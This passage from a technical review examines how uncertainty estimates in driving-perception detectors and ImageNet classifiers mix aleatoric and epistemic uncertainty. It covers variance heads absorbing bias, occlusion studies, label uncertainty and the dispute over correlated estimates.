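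*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) objects that a badly trained model may have very high entropy, which would then count as data uncertainty even though the data are fine. This is a strong objection for perception, because entropy is little help to an engineer trying to find out whether the camera is at fault if poor training can also raise it.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) give the most thorough defence in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*. They argue that uncertainty measures follow from the loss chosen to judge predictions, so there is no need to justify them by a list of desirable properties. The logarithmic loss leads to the entropy decomposition, and squared loss leads to a variance-based measure that stays the same when a range of probabilities moves along the scale. On this view, Wimmer and colleagues' objection to how the entropy measure changes when a range moves is an objection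 to the logarithmic loss, which penalises differences near 0 and 1 more heavily.

Alamri and colleagues also show that the same disagreement can count as either kind of uncertainty. If an engineer plans to deploy one member of the ensemble but has not decided which, the disagreement between members is epistemic. If the engineer deploys the average of all members as a single model, the disagreement becomes part of that model's entropy, which people usually call aleatoric. For the members at 0.9 and 0.1, the split would change from 0.469 aleatoric and 0.531 epistemic to 1 and 0, with the same networks and image.

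This makes the formulas consistent, but it doesn't justify the common assumption about sensors and unfamiliar objects. If the aleatoric share depends on a decision about deployment, a high value alone is not evidence of a noisy sensor.

Their decomposition has a third term, the *bias*, which is the distance between the average prediction and the truth. The usual two-part formula omits it, and where the bias ends up is easiest to see in regression.

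### Where a shared error goes

A variance head learns the average squared error of the prediction. Let the measured distance to the pedestrian be $y = f + \varepsilon$, where $f$ is the true distance and $\varepsilon$ is sensor noise with mean zero and variance $s^2$. Suppose that the network's prediction $\mu$ is wrong and stays fixed. The average squared error is then

$$
\mathbb{E}\left[(y-\mu)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(f-\mu+\varepsilon)^2\right] = (f-\mu)^2 + s^2
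$$

The cross term $2(f-\mu)\varepsilon$ disappears because the noise averages to zero. The best predicted variance is therefore the noise variance plus the squared error of the prediction, $(f-\mu)^2$, and training with this loss pushes the network to output that sum as its aleatoric estimate.

For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 m and every member of an ensemble places a certain kind of pedestrian 0.5 m too far away, each variance head reports a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.54$ m. The epistemic estimate is close to zero because the members make almost the same prediction. The formulas therefore attribute nearly all the uncertainty to sensor noise, although better training could remove 86% of the reported variance.

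Comparing the estimated uncertainty with real errors would not reveal the problem, because the typical error really is 0.54 m. The estimate of total error is correct, and only the cause assigned to it is wrong.

The aleatoric estimate also includes errors that the members do not share. Suppose one of two members predicts 0.5 m too far and the other 0.5 m too near. Each variance head again outputs 0.54 m, and the disagreement gives an epistemic estimate of 0.5 m. The two errors cancel in the average prediction, leaving only the 0.2 m of noise, but the combined uncertainty estimate is 0.73 m.

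The derivation assumes that the variance head has learned from errors like the ones the network will make in use. A network that has memorised its training examples makes smaller errors on them than on new images, so its variance head will predict too little variance for new images. Far from the training data there are no errors to learn from, so the formula does not determine the aleatoric estimate there.

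### How the variance head can hold back the prediction

So far the wrong prediction was fixed. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, found that the variance head can also keep a network from correcting it. Training adjusts the prediction according to the derivative of the loss, which for each example is

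$$
\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu - y}{\sigma^2}
$$

An example with a high predicted variance has less influence on the prediction, because its error is divided by that variance. Suppose the network's errors are about 0.01 in one region and 0.4 in another, and the variance head correctly predicts variances of 0.0001 and 0.16. An example from the accurate region then has an influence of 0.01/0.0001 = 100, and one from the inaccurate region has an influence of 0.4/0.16 = 2.5. The examples with errors 40 times larger have one fortieth of the influence. The imbalance grows as the network improves where it is already accurate, an effect Seitzer and colleagues describe as "rich get richer".

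An experiment on a sine curve with an amplitude of 0.4 and noise of 0.01 demonstrated this. After ten million training updates, the network still fitted part of the curve badly and predicted a large variance there. A network trained with ordinary squared error learned the whole curve in about 100,000 updates. The noise was the same everywhere, so the extra variance came entirely from the poor fit.

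Kendall and Gal presented this weighting as an advantage, which it is when the high variance comes from noise. But Seitzer and colleagues found that in a task of predicting how an object slides when pushed, the network effectively ignored the most important examples, the ones where the objects interacted.

Their remedy, called *beta-NLL*, multiplies each example's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$ and treats this factor as a constant when computing the derivative:

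$$
\frac{\partial L_\beta}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu - y}{\sigma^{2-2\beta}}
$$

With $\beta = 0$ this is the original loss, and with $\beta = 1$ the prediction trains as it would under squared error. Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with $\beta = 0.5$, which would make both regions in the example above pull with a strength of 1.

On a simulated robot arm that picks up and places objects, setting $\beta$ to 0.5 reduced the prediction error by 41% and improved the log-likelihood, which scores the prediction and its predicted variance together. On depth estimation from indoor NYUv2 images, the new loss reduced the error slightly, from 0.385 to 0.379, but the log-likelihood worsened from -4.52 to -7.50, so the predicted variance fit the distances less well.

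Beta-NLL also doesn't remove the mixing. For a fixed wrong prediction, the best variance is still the noise plus the squared error. The new loss helps only by making the prediction less wrong.

### The argument that epistemic estimates omit bias

In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026) use the same formula to argue more broadly that current methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty are "fundamentally incomplete". A network's prediction can differ from the truth because of bias, the average error over many training sets and training runs, or because of variance, the variation in predictions between those sets and runs. More data or a better model can reduce both, so they count both as epistemic. The usual estimates include only the variance, and often only part of it. Members of a standard ensemble all train on the same data, so their disagreement does not reflect how the predictions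 would change with a different training set.

They trained many networks on separate datasets, with several random starts for each, and used the variance across all of them as a reference to measure what is missing. Their first test was an artificial curve that is complicated and almost free of noise on the left, and simple but noisy on the right. On the left, an ensemble of ten networks fitted the curve badly, overestimated the noise and produced predictions that differed little from each other, as we would expect from the calculation with the 0.5 m error.

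With 100 training points, the ensemble's average epistemic variance was 0.007, compared with 0.041 for the reference. With 500 points, it was 0.004, compared with 0.013. Jiménez and colleagues report that the bias was often larger than the epistemic estimate. Their table compares the bias, which is a distance, with a variance, which is a squared distance, but for the ensemble the statement also holds after taking the square root of the variance. With 500 points, the ensemble members typically disagreed by about 0.06, and the bias was 0.10.

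The claim that every method falls below the reference is too strong. With 100 points, the Laplace approximation gave an epistemic variance of 4.2, about 100 times the reference. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower way to sample network weights, gave 2.1.

The second test used data on about 1.2 million New York taxi trips to predict trip duration. Jiménez and colleagues divided the trips into 100 separate training sets and trained five networks on each. The variance across all 500 networks was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from random differences in training. A standard ensemble's estimate was 0.0083, so it captured most of the variance from training but little or none of the rest. The paper gives both 70% and 80% as the share of test trips for which this estimate was too low.

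On the same data, the ensemble's average aleatoric estimate was 0.1222, almost identical to the reference value of 0.1218, although Jiménez and colleagues found larger gaps on the trips with the most bias. The close averages don't refute the claim that bias inflates aleatoric estimates, because the reference value came from the variance heads of networks trained on all the trips. By Jiménez and colleagues' own argument, those heads would also have absorbed any bias, so the comparison can't show how much of the 0.1218 is noise.

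Alamri and colleagues reject the conclusion that the estimates are incomplete. They accept that the bias exists, but they treat it as a check against reality rather than a kind of uncertainty, because it can't be computed from the model alone. Under their definitions, an estimate that follows only the variance is working as expected. The choice of definition makes little difference to someone who relies on a low epistemic estimate as a sign that the network has learned this kind of scene, because the network can still be half a metre off when all its members agree.

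Jiménez and colleagues recommend assessing bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge, and treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. The results for the Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo show that treating the estimates as lower bounds is not safe for every method. Held-out data with one measured distance per scene give only the sum of noise and bias. Separating them takes repeated measurements of the same scene or a more accurate sensor.

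## Hidden and distant road users in two detectors

Road datasets rarely include repeated measurements of the same scene, so they can't be used to separate noise from bias in this way. But many record how far away each road user is and how much of it is hidden. On the usual reading, a distant or half-hidden pedestrian should have a high aleatoric estimate, because the data contain too little information. The epistemic estimate should be low if the training set has many similar cases. Two early studies tested this, one with a camera and one with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points.

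### Partly hidden pedestrians in camera images

In *Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection*, Kraus and Dietmayer (2019) modified YOLOv3, a fast detector that divides the image into grid cells and predicts several boxes for each cell. Each box starts from one of nine preset sizes, called *anchors*, and the network adjusts it to fit the object. Kraus and Dietmayer added a variance head with four outputs per box, for its horizontal position, vertical position, width and height. For the epistemic estimate, they added dropout to 15 layers near the output and ran those layers 50 times per image.

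Their dataset was EuroCity Persons, which has about 47,000 street images and labels for some 218,000 pedestrians. Each label gives the level of occlusion in four steps, from fully visible to more than 80% hidden. For every labelled person, Kraus and Dietmayer took the box that the training procedure assigns to that person. They then calculated the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, between the occlusion level and the aleatoric variance:

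| Anchor | People | Correlation for box width | Correlation for box height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 164 | 0.070 | -0.005 |
| 2 | 408 | 0.359 | 0.214 |
| 3 | 828 | 0.490 | 0.383 |
| 4 | 1,821 | 0.499 | 0.202 |
| 5 | 2,668 | 0.474 | 0.239 |
| 6 | 3,252 | 0.466 | 0.349 |
| 7 | 5,635 | 0.392 | 0.445 |
| 8 | 5,825 | 0.254 | 0.371 |
| 9 | 3,936 | 0.025 | 0.140 |

Even at the highest correlation, 0.499, occlusion accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the variance. Anchor 9 shows almost no correlation with width, and with 3,936 people, a small sample is unlikely to be the reason. However, each correlation compares people whose boxes are roughly the same size. These people tend to be at similar distances, so distance is less likely to explain the result than if all the boxes had been pooled.

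Kraus and Dietmayer report that the epistemic variance did not correlate with occlusion, but they give no figures. The noise claim predicts this result, but the network's design may also have contributed to it. Dropout affected only the later layers, and the image passed through the earlier layers just once, so all 50 runs shared the same extracted features and could differ only in how they used them. Heavily hidden people tend to be rarer in road data than visible ones, so a somewhat higher epistemic estimate for them would have been reasonable.

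The maps of both estimates also showed low variance in horizontal position in a strip down the middle of a person and high variance on either side. A likely cause is that YOLOv3 trains only one cell to predict each person, so the cells next to it have not learned to place the box well. Sensor noise is a less likely cause, because the camera image is no noisier a few pixels to one side of a pedestrian. If training is the cause, the aleatoric estimate in those cells does not measure sensor noise.

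Variances from different anchors were not comparable because their typical values differed. A hidden pedestrian in one anchor could have a lower variance than a fully visible one in another, so a single alarm threshold for the whole detector would not work. Kraus and Dietmayer left rescaling the anchors to future work.

The epistemic estimate for *objectness*, the probability that a box contains any object, was even less useful. Its mutual information was close to zero on the background and highest at the centre of people, and it increased with the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. Correct detections therefore had the highest epistemic estimates. Kraus and Dietmayer suggest that the network became very confident about the background because most of every training image is background.

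If the network mistook a pedestrian for background in every dropout run, the epistemic estimate would be low, and a warning system that relies on it could fail when a warning is needed most.

The class scores gave more sensible results. Their mutual information rose for pushchairs and for pedestrians standing in front of a bicycle, who look partly like riders. Humans would usually have no trouble with such images, so the uncertainty probably comes from what the network has not learned.

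The same experiments could also have tested the shift claim. A network trained only on daytime images had a miss rate of 11.0 by day and 24.2 at night. Kraus and Dietmayer compared the miss rates but not the uncertainty estimates, so we don't know whether the epistemic estimate also rose at night.

### Boxes drawn around parts that nobody could see

The correlation between occlusion and aleatoric variance may come from the annotations rather than from sensor noise. Annotators of EuroCity Persons drew each box around the whole person, including the hidden part, so they had to guess where that part ended. The network is trained to reproduce these guesses, and Kraus and Dietmayer suggest that when it can't, it may predict a high variance, which would keep its loss low.

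Suppose a parked car hides pedestrians from the waist down, and the annotators' guesses about the position of the feet have a standard deviation of 10 pixels. A variance head trained on these labels should learn a standard deviation of at least 10 pixels, even if the camera has no noise. If all annotators instead follow the same rule and make every box seven times as tall as the head, the labels become predictable, and the variance head can predict almost no variance for feet that nobody saw. The aleatoric estimate therefore depends on how much the labels vary, which may be more or less than the true uncertainty. With one annotator per box, this variation is visible only across similar pedestrians, whereas several annotators per image would show it directly.

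Some evidence suggests that detectors learn to infer the hidden parts of people. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) calculated how tall the pedestrians in the KITTI driving dataset would be if a detector's boxes were correct. The median was 1.83 m for fully visible pedestrians and 1.81 m for largely hidden ones, so the detector usually drew the box around the whole person. But 15% of its boxes for largely hidden people were more than 10% too short, compared with 1% for fully visible people. A variance head would learn from this larger spread of errors. The reference boxes for hidden people are also partly guesses, so the detector's agreement with them does not prove that it located the feet correctly.

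Lidar data can be used to estimate the uncertainty of a label. In *Labels Are Not Perfect*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2020) assume that annotators place boxes correctly on average, and that each laser point comes from a nearby part of the car's surface, plus noise. Bayes' rule then gives the range of boxes that could have produced the points. A car seen from one corner returns points from only two of its sides, so the positions of the other two remain uncertain. In a worked example with three points and noise of 0.2 m, they report a standard deviation of 0.09 m for the visible edges and 0.30 m for the hidden ones.

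These figures do not follow from the example's assumptions. Each visible edge has two points, which gives a standard deviation of $0.2/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.14$ m. The hidden edges have no points, and the example uses a standard deviation of 100 m for the car's length and width, which barely constrains its size. The hidden edges would then be uncertain by almost 90 m. In practice, knowing how long and wide cars usually are reduces this uncertainty. For real data, Feng and colleagues take that knowledge from the spread of the annotated boxes.

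On KITTI and the Waymo driving dataset, the inferred uncertainty was lowest at the nearest corner of a car and highest at the farthest. It also increased with distance and when there were fewer laser points. This is reasonable, but the method calculates uncertainty from the number and position of the points, so these results partly follow from the method itself. The datasets don't record the true label errors, so the inferred uncertainty can't be checked against them.

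Feng and colleagues then used the label uncertainty to train a detector. Let $\bar y$ be the annotated value, $\sigma_p^2$ its inferred variance, $\hat y$ the prediction and $\hat\sigma^2$ the predicted variance. The loss is

$$
L = \log\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sigma_p} + \frac{\sigma_p^2 + (\bar y-\hat y)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2}
$$

and for a fixed prediction, the best variance is $\hat\sigma^2 = \sigma_p^2 + (\bar y-\hat y)^2$. The network therefore learns not to claim more certainty than the label has. But if annotators' boxes scatter around the true ones, the squared error already includes that scatter, and the sum counts it twice.

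Compared with an ordinary variance head, the new loss raised the average precision for cars from 88.6 to 92.2 in KITTI's easy category. In the hard category, which contains the most heavily hidden cars, it raised precision from 78.7 to 79.2. This was the smallest gain, although one would expect label uncertainty to help most with hidden cars. Giving every label the same small variance did slightly better in that category, at 79.5, so the benefit may come partly from preventing overconfident predictions in general.

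*GLENet* (2022) uses a learned model, rather than an explicit one, to generate several plausible boxes for the same partial scan, and takes their variance as the label uncertainty. The method was motivated by annotators sometimes giving very different boxes to objects with similar laser points. Like the 2020 method, it attributes to the labels a spread that an ordinary variance head would attribute to the data.

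### Distance and box accuracy in a lidar detector

Feng, Rosenbaum and Dietmayer (2018), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, studied a detector that looks for vehicles in lidar scans, seen from above. They trained it on 9,918 KITTI scans and tested it on 2,010 scans from other drives. A variance head predicted the uncertainty of the box's eight corners, and 40 dropout runs gave the epistemic estimate. The results for box position looked like a clean separation:

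| | Correlation with distance | Relation to box accuracy | Relation to occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric variance | 0.537 | Little | Higher at hidden corners in example scenes |
| Epistemic variance | -0.029 | Lower for more accurate boxes | Not given |

The correlation with distance makes sense for lidar, because a car returns fewer points when it is farther away. In one sequence, aleatoric variance rose steadily as a car drove off, while epistemic variance showed no trend. The separation was less complete in the vertical direction, where epistemic variance had a correlation of 0.202 with distance.

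Later results for other lidar data were similar. *Capturing Object Detection Uncertainty in Multi-Layer Grid Maps* (2019) found that aleatoric estimates were larger than epistemic ones and seemed to depend more on distance. In their 2020 review, Feng and colleagues found that aleatoric estimates for KITTI cars correlated much more strongly with distance in lidar data than in camera images.

The evidence on occlusion is weaker. In the scenes they show, Feng and colleagues found higher variances for the corners on a car's far side than for the same car's corners facing the sensor. But they did not calculate how variance correlates with the amount of occlusion. Every car hides its own far side, so this comparison does not show what happens to the variance when another object covers the car.

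Their epistemic estimates for the vehicle class were often high for vans, trucks and "ghost" detections, where there was no vehicle. The training data contained few large vehicles, so the shift claim predicts the higher estimates for vans and trucks. However, this observation came from examples, with no count of how many large vehicles the estimate missed. As in the camera study, dropout was applied to only some of the last layers, so the estimate did not include uncertainty about the earlier layers.

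The weak relation between aleatoric variance and box accuracy is hard to explain, because a variance head learns from the size of prediction errors and should predict a higher variance for boxes that tend to be wrong. The ghosts may be one reason. Detectors normally learn box positions only from real objects, so the variance head had no position errors to learn from where there was no vehicle. Ghosts also count as the least accurate boxes, so arbitrary variances on them could hide a relation that exists for real vehicles.

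### What later detectors add

Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming the Limitations of Localization Uncertainty*, found the opposite for accuracy when they added a variance head to EfficientDet, a camera-based detector, and tested it on KITTI and BDD100K. The aleatoric estimate was higher for less accurate boxes, smaller objects and lower-quality images. They matched each labelled object with the nearest detection, so ghosts had less influence on this comparison than they could have had in the 2018 study.

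More recent papers also found that predicted uncertainty tracks accuracy. In *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026), the average position error of a KITTI detector rose from 0.129 to 0.488 between the lowest and highest levels of predicted uncertainty. *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (2024) found that aleatoric estimates were better than epistemic ones at telling badly placed boxes from good ones, particularly in noisy datasets. The 2018 result that only epistemic estimates track accuracy therefore seems specific to that detector or to how the boxes were compared.

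Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues also measured the effect of occlusion. On BDD100K, with traffic lights and signs excluded, the aleatoric estimate was on average 34% lower for visible objects than for hidden ones. The relation was weaker when lights and signs were included. Only 8% of them were hidden, yet the network predicted about twice as much uncertainty for them as for other classes. A visible traffic light could therefore have a higher aleatoric estimate than a half-hidden car, so a system cannot determine from the estimate alone whether an object is hidden.

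The 34% could also partly reflect distance. In KITTI, Onyenweaku and colleagues found that hidden pedestrians were 16.9 m away on average and visible ones 13.2 m. Distance alone distinguished heavily hidden pedestrians from visible ones with an AUROC of 0.624, so an uncertainty estimate that responded only to distance would appear to detect occlusion somewhat better than chance. Comparing only pedestrians at similar distances avoids this problem. None of the uncertainty studies described here did so explicitly, although Kraus and Dietmayer came close by using separate anchors.

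*Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) estimated both types of uncertainty for YOLOv8 detectors. In one video with 2,878 detections, the aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.48 with the box error but only 0.048 with the epistemic estimate. The epistemic estimate fell from 0.57 for the smallest detector to 0.24 for the largest, whereas the aleatoric estimate depended mostly on the dataset.

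The paper takes this lack of correlation as confirmation that the two uncertainties are separate. The result is better than two estimates that rise and fall together, but an epistemic estimate that varied at random would also be uncorrelated with the aleatoric one. A stronger test would be to hide part of a familiar object and check that only the aleatoric estimate changed. The later papers concentrate on box error, distance and model size, so the main evidence that epistemic estimates do not respond to occlusion is still a remark by Kraus and Dietmayer, given without figures.

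### What kind of uncertainty is occlusion?

Such a test would need a rule for which estimate should respond, and the rule is not obvious for occlusion. *UnGAP* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), which presents a network that finds cracks in images of structures, lists occlusion as a cause of aleatoric uncertainty. It calls this uncertainty irreducible because improving the model does not remove it from the image. Uncertainty from occlusion could also count as epistemic, because a pedestrian either is or is not behind the obstacle.

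The scene has only one true answer, but so does a grainy image of a person at dusk or a distant car that returns three laser points. If having a single true answer made uncertainty epistemic, nearly all uncertainty about what is in front of a vehicle would be epistemic, and the distinction would be of little use for perception.

By the definition used so far, uncertainty about what is behind a van is aleatoric if $x$ is a single camera image. Even if we knew $p(y \mid x)$ exactly, we would know only how often there is a pedestrian behind the van in such images. Li and colleagues also classify this uncertainty as aleatoric.

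However, this uncertainty is irreducible only for a fixed image $x$. A view from further to the side, the next video frame or a sensor in another place may show what the first image did not. This new input can settle the question without any change to the network. More training images may not help, because they do not show what is behind this particular van.

In *Uncertainty Quantification of Collaborative Detection for Self-Driving*, Su, Li and colleagues (2022) tested detectors in simulated traffic at intersections, where two to five vehicles could share their lidar data. Average precision rose from 46.5 with one vehicle's lidar to 66.6 when the vehicles shared features computed by their networks, and to 69.8 when they shared the raw points. Sharing improved coverage of the scene, including parts that were hidden or far from the first vehicle, but did not make the individual sensors less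 noisy.

Su and colleagues describe aleatoric uncertainty as inherent measurement noise from the sensor. They do not report whether the predicted variance fell when vehicles shared data, but they do give the negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. With a variance head alone, it improved from 13.2 to 10.0 when vehicles shared features but worsened to 14.7 when they shared raw points, even though detection was best in that case. A wider view therefore does not guarantee that the variance head will describe the remaining errors well.

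Their combined method also could not have tested the usual interpretation of occlusion. It estimates epistemic uncertainty from the spread of all the errors on a validation set and adds the same amount to every box. This estimate therefore cannot be higher for a hidden or unfamiliar car, and it includes errors caused by noise.

Some of the uncertainty about a hidden object comes from insufficient training. A network trained on few images of people may predict poorly how far the legs extend below a visible head and shoulders. With more examples it can learn typical proportions, as the detector in the KITTI comparison had largely done. The remaining uncertainty comes from differences in people's height and posture. If the obstacle is of a kind absent from the training data, such as an unusual cart, the network may also misplace the boundary between the obstacle and the person. A half-hidden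 pedestrian can therefore involve both kinds of uncertainty, and an epistemic estimate that responds to occlusion is not necessarily entangled with the aleatoric one.

For a driving system, it may be simpler to measure visibility directly. *Uncertainty-Driven Efficient Communication for UAV-Based Collaborative Perception* (2026) does this for drones that share their observations, computing an "observational" uncertainty from the density of lidar points, separately from the detection model's uncertainty. It treats regions with few or no points as distant or hidden, and the drone requests help from other drones there. Density alone is a rough guide to visibility, because empty air also returns no points.

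Onyenweaku and colleagues detect hidden pedestrians by comparing two estimates of distance from the same camera image. The first is based on the height of the detector's box, and is usually correct even for a partly hidden person because the box covers the whole body. The second is the distance to the nearest surface inside the box, taken from a network that predicts the depth of each pixel. If a car hides the person's legs, that surface is part of the car. In one image, the estimates for a hidden pedestrian were 20.8 m from the box height and 13.6 m from the nearest surface.

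Multiplying the nearest depth by the box height in pixels gives a score for ranking pedestrians by how likely they are to be hidden, with lower values suggesting occlusion. The score needs no occlusion labels, and on KITTI it distinguished heavily hidden pedestrians from visible ones with an AUROC of 0.909. The AUROC was between 0.894 and 0.925 within fixed distance ranges, so the result does not come from hidden people being farther away.

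The detector missed 27% of the largely hidden pedestrians, compared with 3% of the visible ones. The AUROC was still 0.888 when computed with the annotators' boxes for all pedestrians, including those the detector had missed. Those boxes are not available in use, so a score or variance attached to detected boxes cannot indicate a pedestrian the detector missed. A map of poorly observed regions can still mark where that pedestrian might be.

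## The ImageNet benchmark and the dispute over correlated estimates

Most studies on detectors tested one or two networks each. Image classification, which assigns one label to a whole image, is a simpler task and makes it easier to compare many methods under the same conditions. The largest such comparison found that the aleatoric and epistemic estimates were almost perfectly correlated. Researchers have since disputed whether this is evidence of entanglement.

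### An early report that the estimates interact

Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, took the variance head and logit noise that Kendall and Gal had used with dropout and combined them with other sampling methods. Besides ensembles, they tried DropConnect, which switches off random connections instead of whole units, and Flipout, which learns a Gaussian distribution for each weight and samples from it. They expected only the epistemic estimate to depend on the method and the aleatoric estimate to stay about the same, since the noise belongs to the data.

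Both the aleatoric and the epistemic estimates changed with the method. In one test, the networks learned a curve whose noise grew from left to right, then made predictions beyond the right-hand end of the training data. Ensembles and Flipout predicted a constant amount of noise there, while a single network with a variance head predicted that the noise would keep growing. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori conclude that aleatoric estimates are unreliable outside the training data. The true noise did keep growing, but nothing in the training data guaranteed this, so the constant estimate was not unreasonable.

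Another test used photographs of faces. Ten people had labelled each photograph, choosing from eight emotions. For the five faces on which the annotators disagreed most, Flipout gave an epistemic estimate of almost zero, even where its prediction was wrong. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori advise against using Flipout to separate the two uncertainties.

This evidence is mainly plots and a handful of faces, with no measure of how strongly the estimates interact. A difference between methods is also not quite the same as entanglement, because a method can estimate aleatoric uncertainty poorly for reasons unrelated to epistemic uncertainty.

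### Nineteen methods on the same images

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) made a much larger comparison in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They reimplemented 19 methods and tested them on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). For ImageNet, they started from a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network already trained on the task, and trained it further with each method. One method ran into memory problems on ImageNet, leaving 18. They repeated the runs with five random seeds and used about a year and a half of processor time.

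Twelve of the methods, including ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation, give a range of predictions for each image, which the entropy decomposition requires. Mucsányi and colleagues computed the aleatoric and epistemic estimates for every test image, then the rank correlation between them. On ImageNet, the correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve. On CIFAR-10, it was above 0.93 for eleven of the twelve, although the conference version of the paper puts that lower limit at 0.88.

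A rank correlation of 0.99 means that the two estimates put the images in nearly the same order. If an engineer sent the images with the highest epistemic estimates to a human and requested new pictures for those with the highest aleatoric estimates, the two groups would contain mostly the same images.

The correlations were similarly high when the estimates came from the *Bregman decomposition*, which measures epistemic uncertainty by how far the individual predictions lie from a central one. They also remained high when the variance of the predicted probabilities replaced mutual information as the epistemic estimate.

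### How much correlation is unavoidable?

Some of the correlation between the estimates may reflect a real correlation between the two uncertainties. Most ImageNet photographs have one obvious label, so a network has fewer ambiguous ones to learn from. An ambiguous image may therefore have high epistemic uncertainty as well as high aleatoric uncertainty.

To find out how much this matters, Mucsányi and colleagues replaced the aleatoric estimate with annotator disagreement. They measured disagreement as the entropy of each image's labels in ImageNet-ReaL, for which several people had relabelled the test images. The correlation between this entropy and the Bregman form of the networks' epistemic estimates was at most 0.45, and on CIFAR-10 it was at most 0.39. Because both figures are far below 0.78, Mucsányi and colleagues attribute the rest of the correlation to the formulas.

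However, 0.45 is not a dependable upper limit, because labels from several people are only a rough measure of true aleatoric uncertainty, and random error in a measure weakens its correlation with other quantities. Suppose true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty correlate at 0.8, the epistemic estimate is perfect, and annotator disagreement correlates at only 0.5 with true aleatoric uncertainty. If the annotators' errors are random, the measured correlation will be about 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

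The allowance could also be too high. If the epistemic estimate is entangled, ambiguity affects it even where the network has learned everything it could, and this effect accounts for some of the 0.45. The real correlation therefore seems moderate, but it could be much higher or lower.

### Annotator disagreement and corrupted images

Mucsányi and colleagues also used annotator disagreement to test the aleatoric estimates. For almost all methods, the rank correlation between the uncertainty estimate and the entropy of the annotators' labels was between 0.37 and 0.46. The test favoured the methods, because the researchers chose the best of up to fourteen ways to turn each method's predictions into a single number. The highest possible correlation is below 1, because many images have exactly the same entropy, often zero.

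The epistemic part of the entropy decomposition also did notably well on this test. According to the noise claim, it should not respond to ambiguity at all. But if ambiguous images are the ones with few similar training examples, a correct epistemic estimate would also respond to ambiguity.

To add epistemic uncertainty, Mucsányi and colleagues used ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with blur, noise and similar damage at five levels of severity. If the damage raised only epistemic uncertainty, the two estimates should have become much less correlated. On ImageNet, the correlations fell only slightly. On CIFAR-10, the correlation rose for the method where it had been lowest, a "shallow" ensemble whose members share most of their layers.

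They also mixed clean and damaged images in equal numbers and checked how well each estimate separated the two. At severity level two, which lowered accuracy by 27%, the aleatoric estimate almost always separated them better, contradicting the claim about shift.

Corrupting the images may have raised both kinds of uncertainty, though. Blur can remove the detail that distinguishes two breeds of dog, which would make even a perfect network less certain. De Jong and colleagues add that a network may have learned from its training images that compression artifacts make a label less predictable. They therefore consider such corruptions unsuitable for testing whether a method separates the two uncertainties.

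The best detector of damaged images was the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal features are from those typical of each class. Its scores were uncorrelated with annotator disagreement. When Mucsányi and colleagues paired it with the entropy of an ordinary network, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.15. They take this low correlation as further proof that ImageNet itself does not force the estimates to correlate, and they consider the pairing a promising way to separate them.

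The pair's low correlation is weaker evidence that it separates the two uncertainties than it appears. The Mahalanobis method was the only one trained on examples of damaged images, and those examples had the same severity as the test images. At severity level three, ensembles overtook it, and at levels four and five it did worse than the entropy of an ordinary network. It may have learned to recognise a particular degree of damage rather than unfamiliar images in general. A bad estimate can also easily produce a low correlation. If the true uncertainties correlate at about 0.45, good estimates of them should too.

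On ImageNet, nearly all the methods ranked wrong predictions as more uncertain than correct ones about as well on damaged images as on clean ones, even when accuracy fell below 25%. The estimates were therefore useful for anyone who only needs total uncertainty, even though they may not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

### The objection that correlation proves nothing

In the February 2026 version of their paper, de Jong and colleagues object to using these correlations as evidence at all. If the true uncertainties go together in a dataset, good estimates of them must go together too. Let $U_a$ and $U_e$ be the true uncertainties, and suppose that the estimates follow them with some random error:

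$$
u_a = \alpha U_a + \varepsilon_a, \qquad u_e = \beta U_e + \varepsilon_e
$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive, and the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true uncertainties. The covariance of the estimates, which has the same sign as their correlation, is then

$$
\mathrm{Cov}(u_a, u_e) = \alpha\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(U_a, U_e)
$$

If the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties are positively correlated, accurate estimates of them will be too. But the estimates will also be perfectly correlated if a network simply outputs its total uncertainty for both. We therefore can't tell from a high correlation alone whether the estimates are good or useless.

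This much is correct, but de Jong and colleagues go further and describe a high correlation on datasets like ImageNet as a sign of a well-calibrated model. Their own assumptions do not support that. With $\rho$ for correlation, the same two equations give

$$
\rho(u_a,u_e) = \rho(U_a,U_e)\;\rho(u_a,U_a)\;\rho(u_e,U_e)
$$

None of the three factors can exceed 1, so random errors can only weaken the correlation. If the true uncertainties correlate at 0.45 and each estimate correlates at 0.8 with its own target, the estimates should correlate at 0.45 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.29. For two estimates of this kind to correlate at 0.99, the true uncertainties would have to correlate at least at 0.99.

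If estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are more correlated than the true uncertainties, that is evidence of entanglement, but nobody knows the true correlation for ImageNet. Values near 0.99 are hard to explain without entanglement, because some images are surely ambiguous but familiar. A value of 0.78 is less clear because the allowance of 0.45 is so uncertain. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz et al., 2026) avoids the problem by using data whose true uncertainties are known, where part of the correlation is real and only the excess counts as entanglement.

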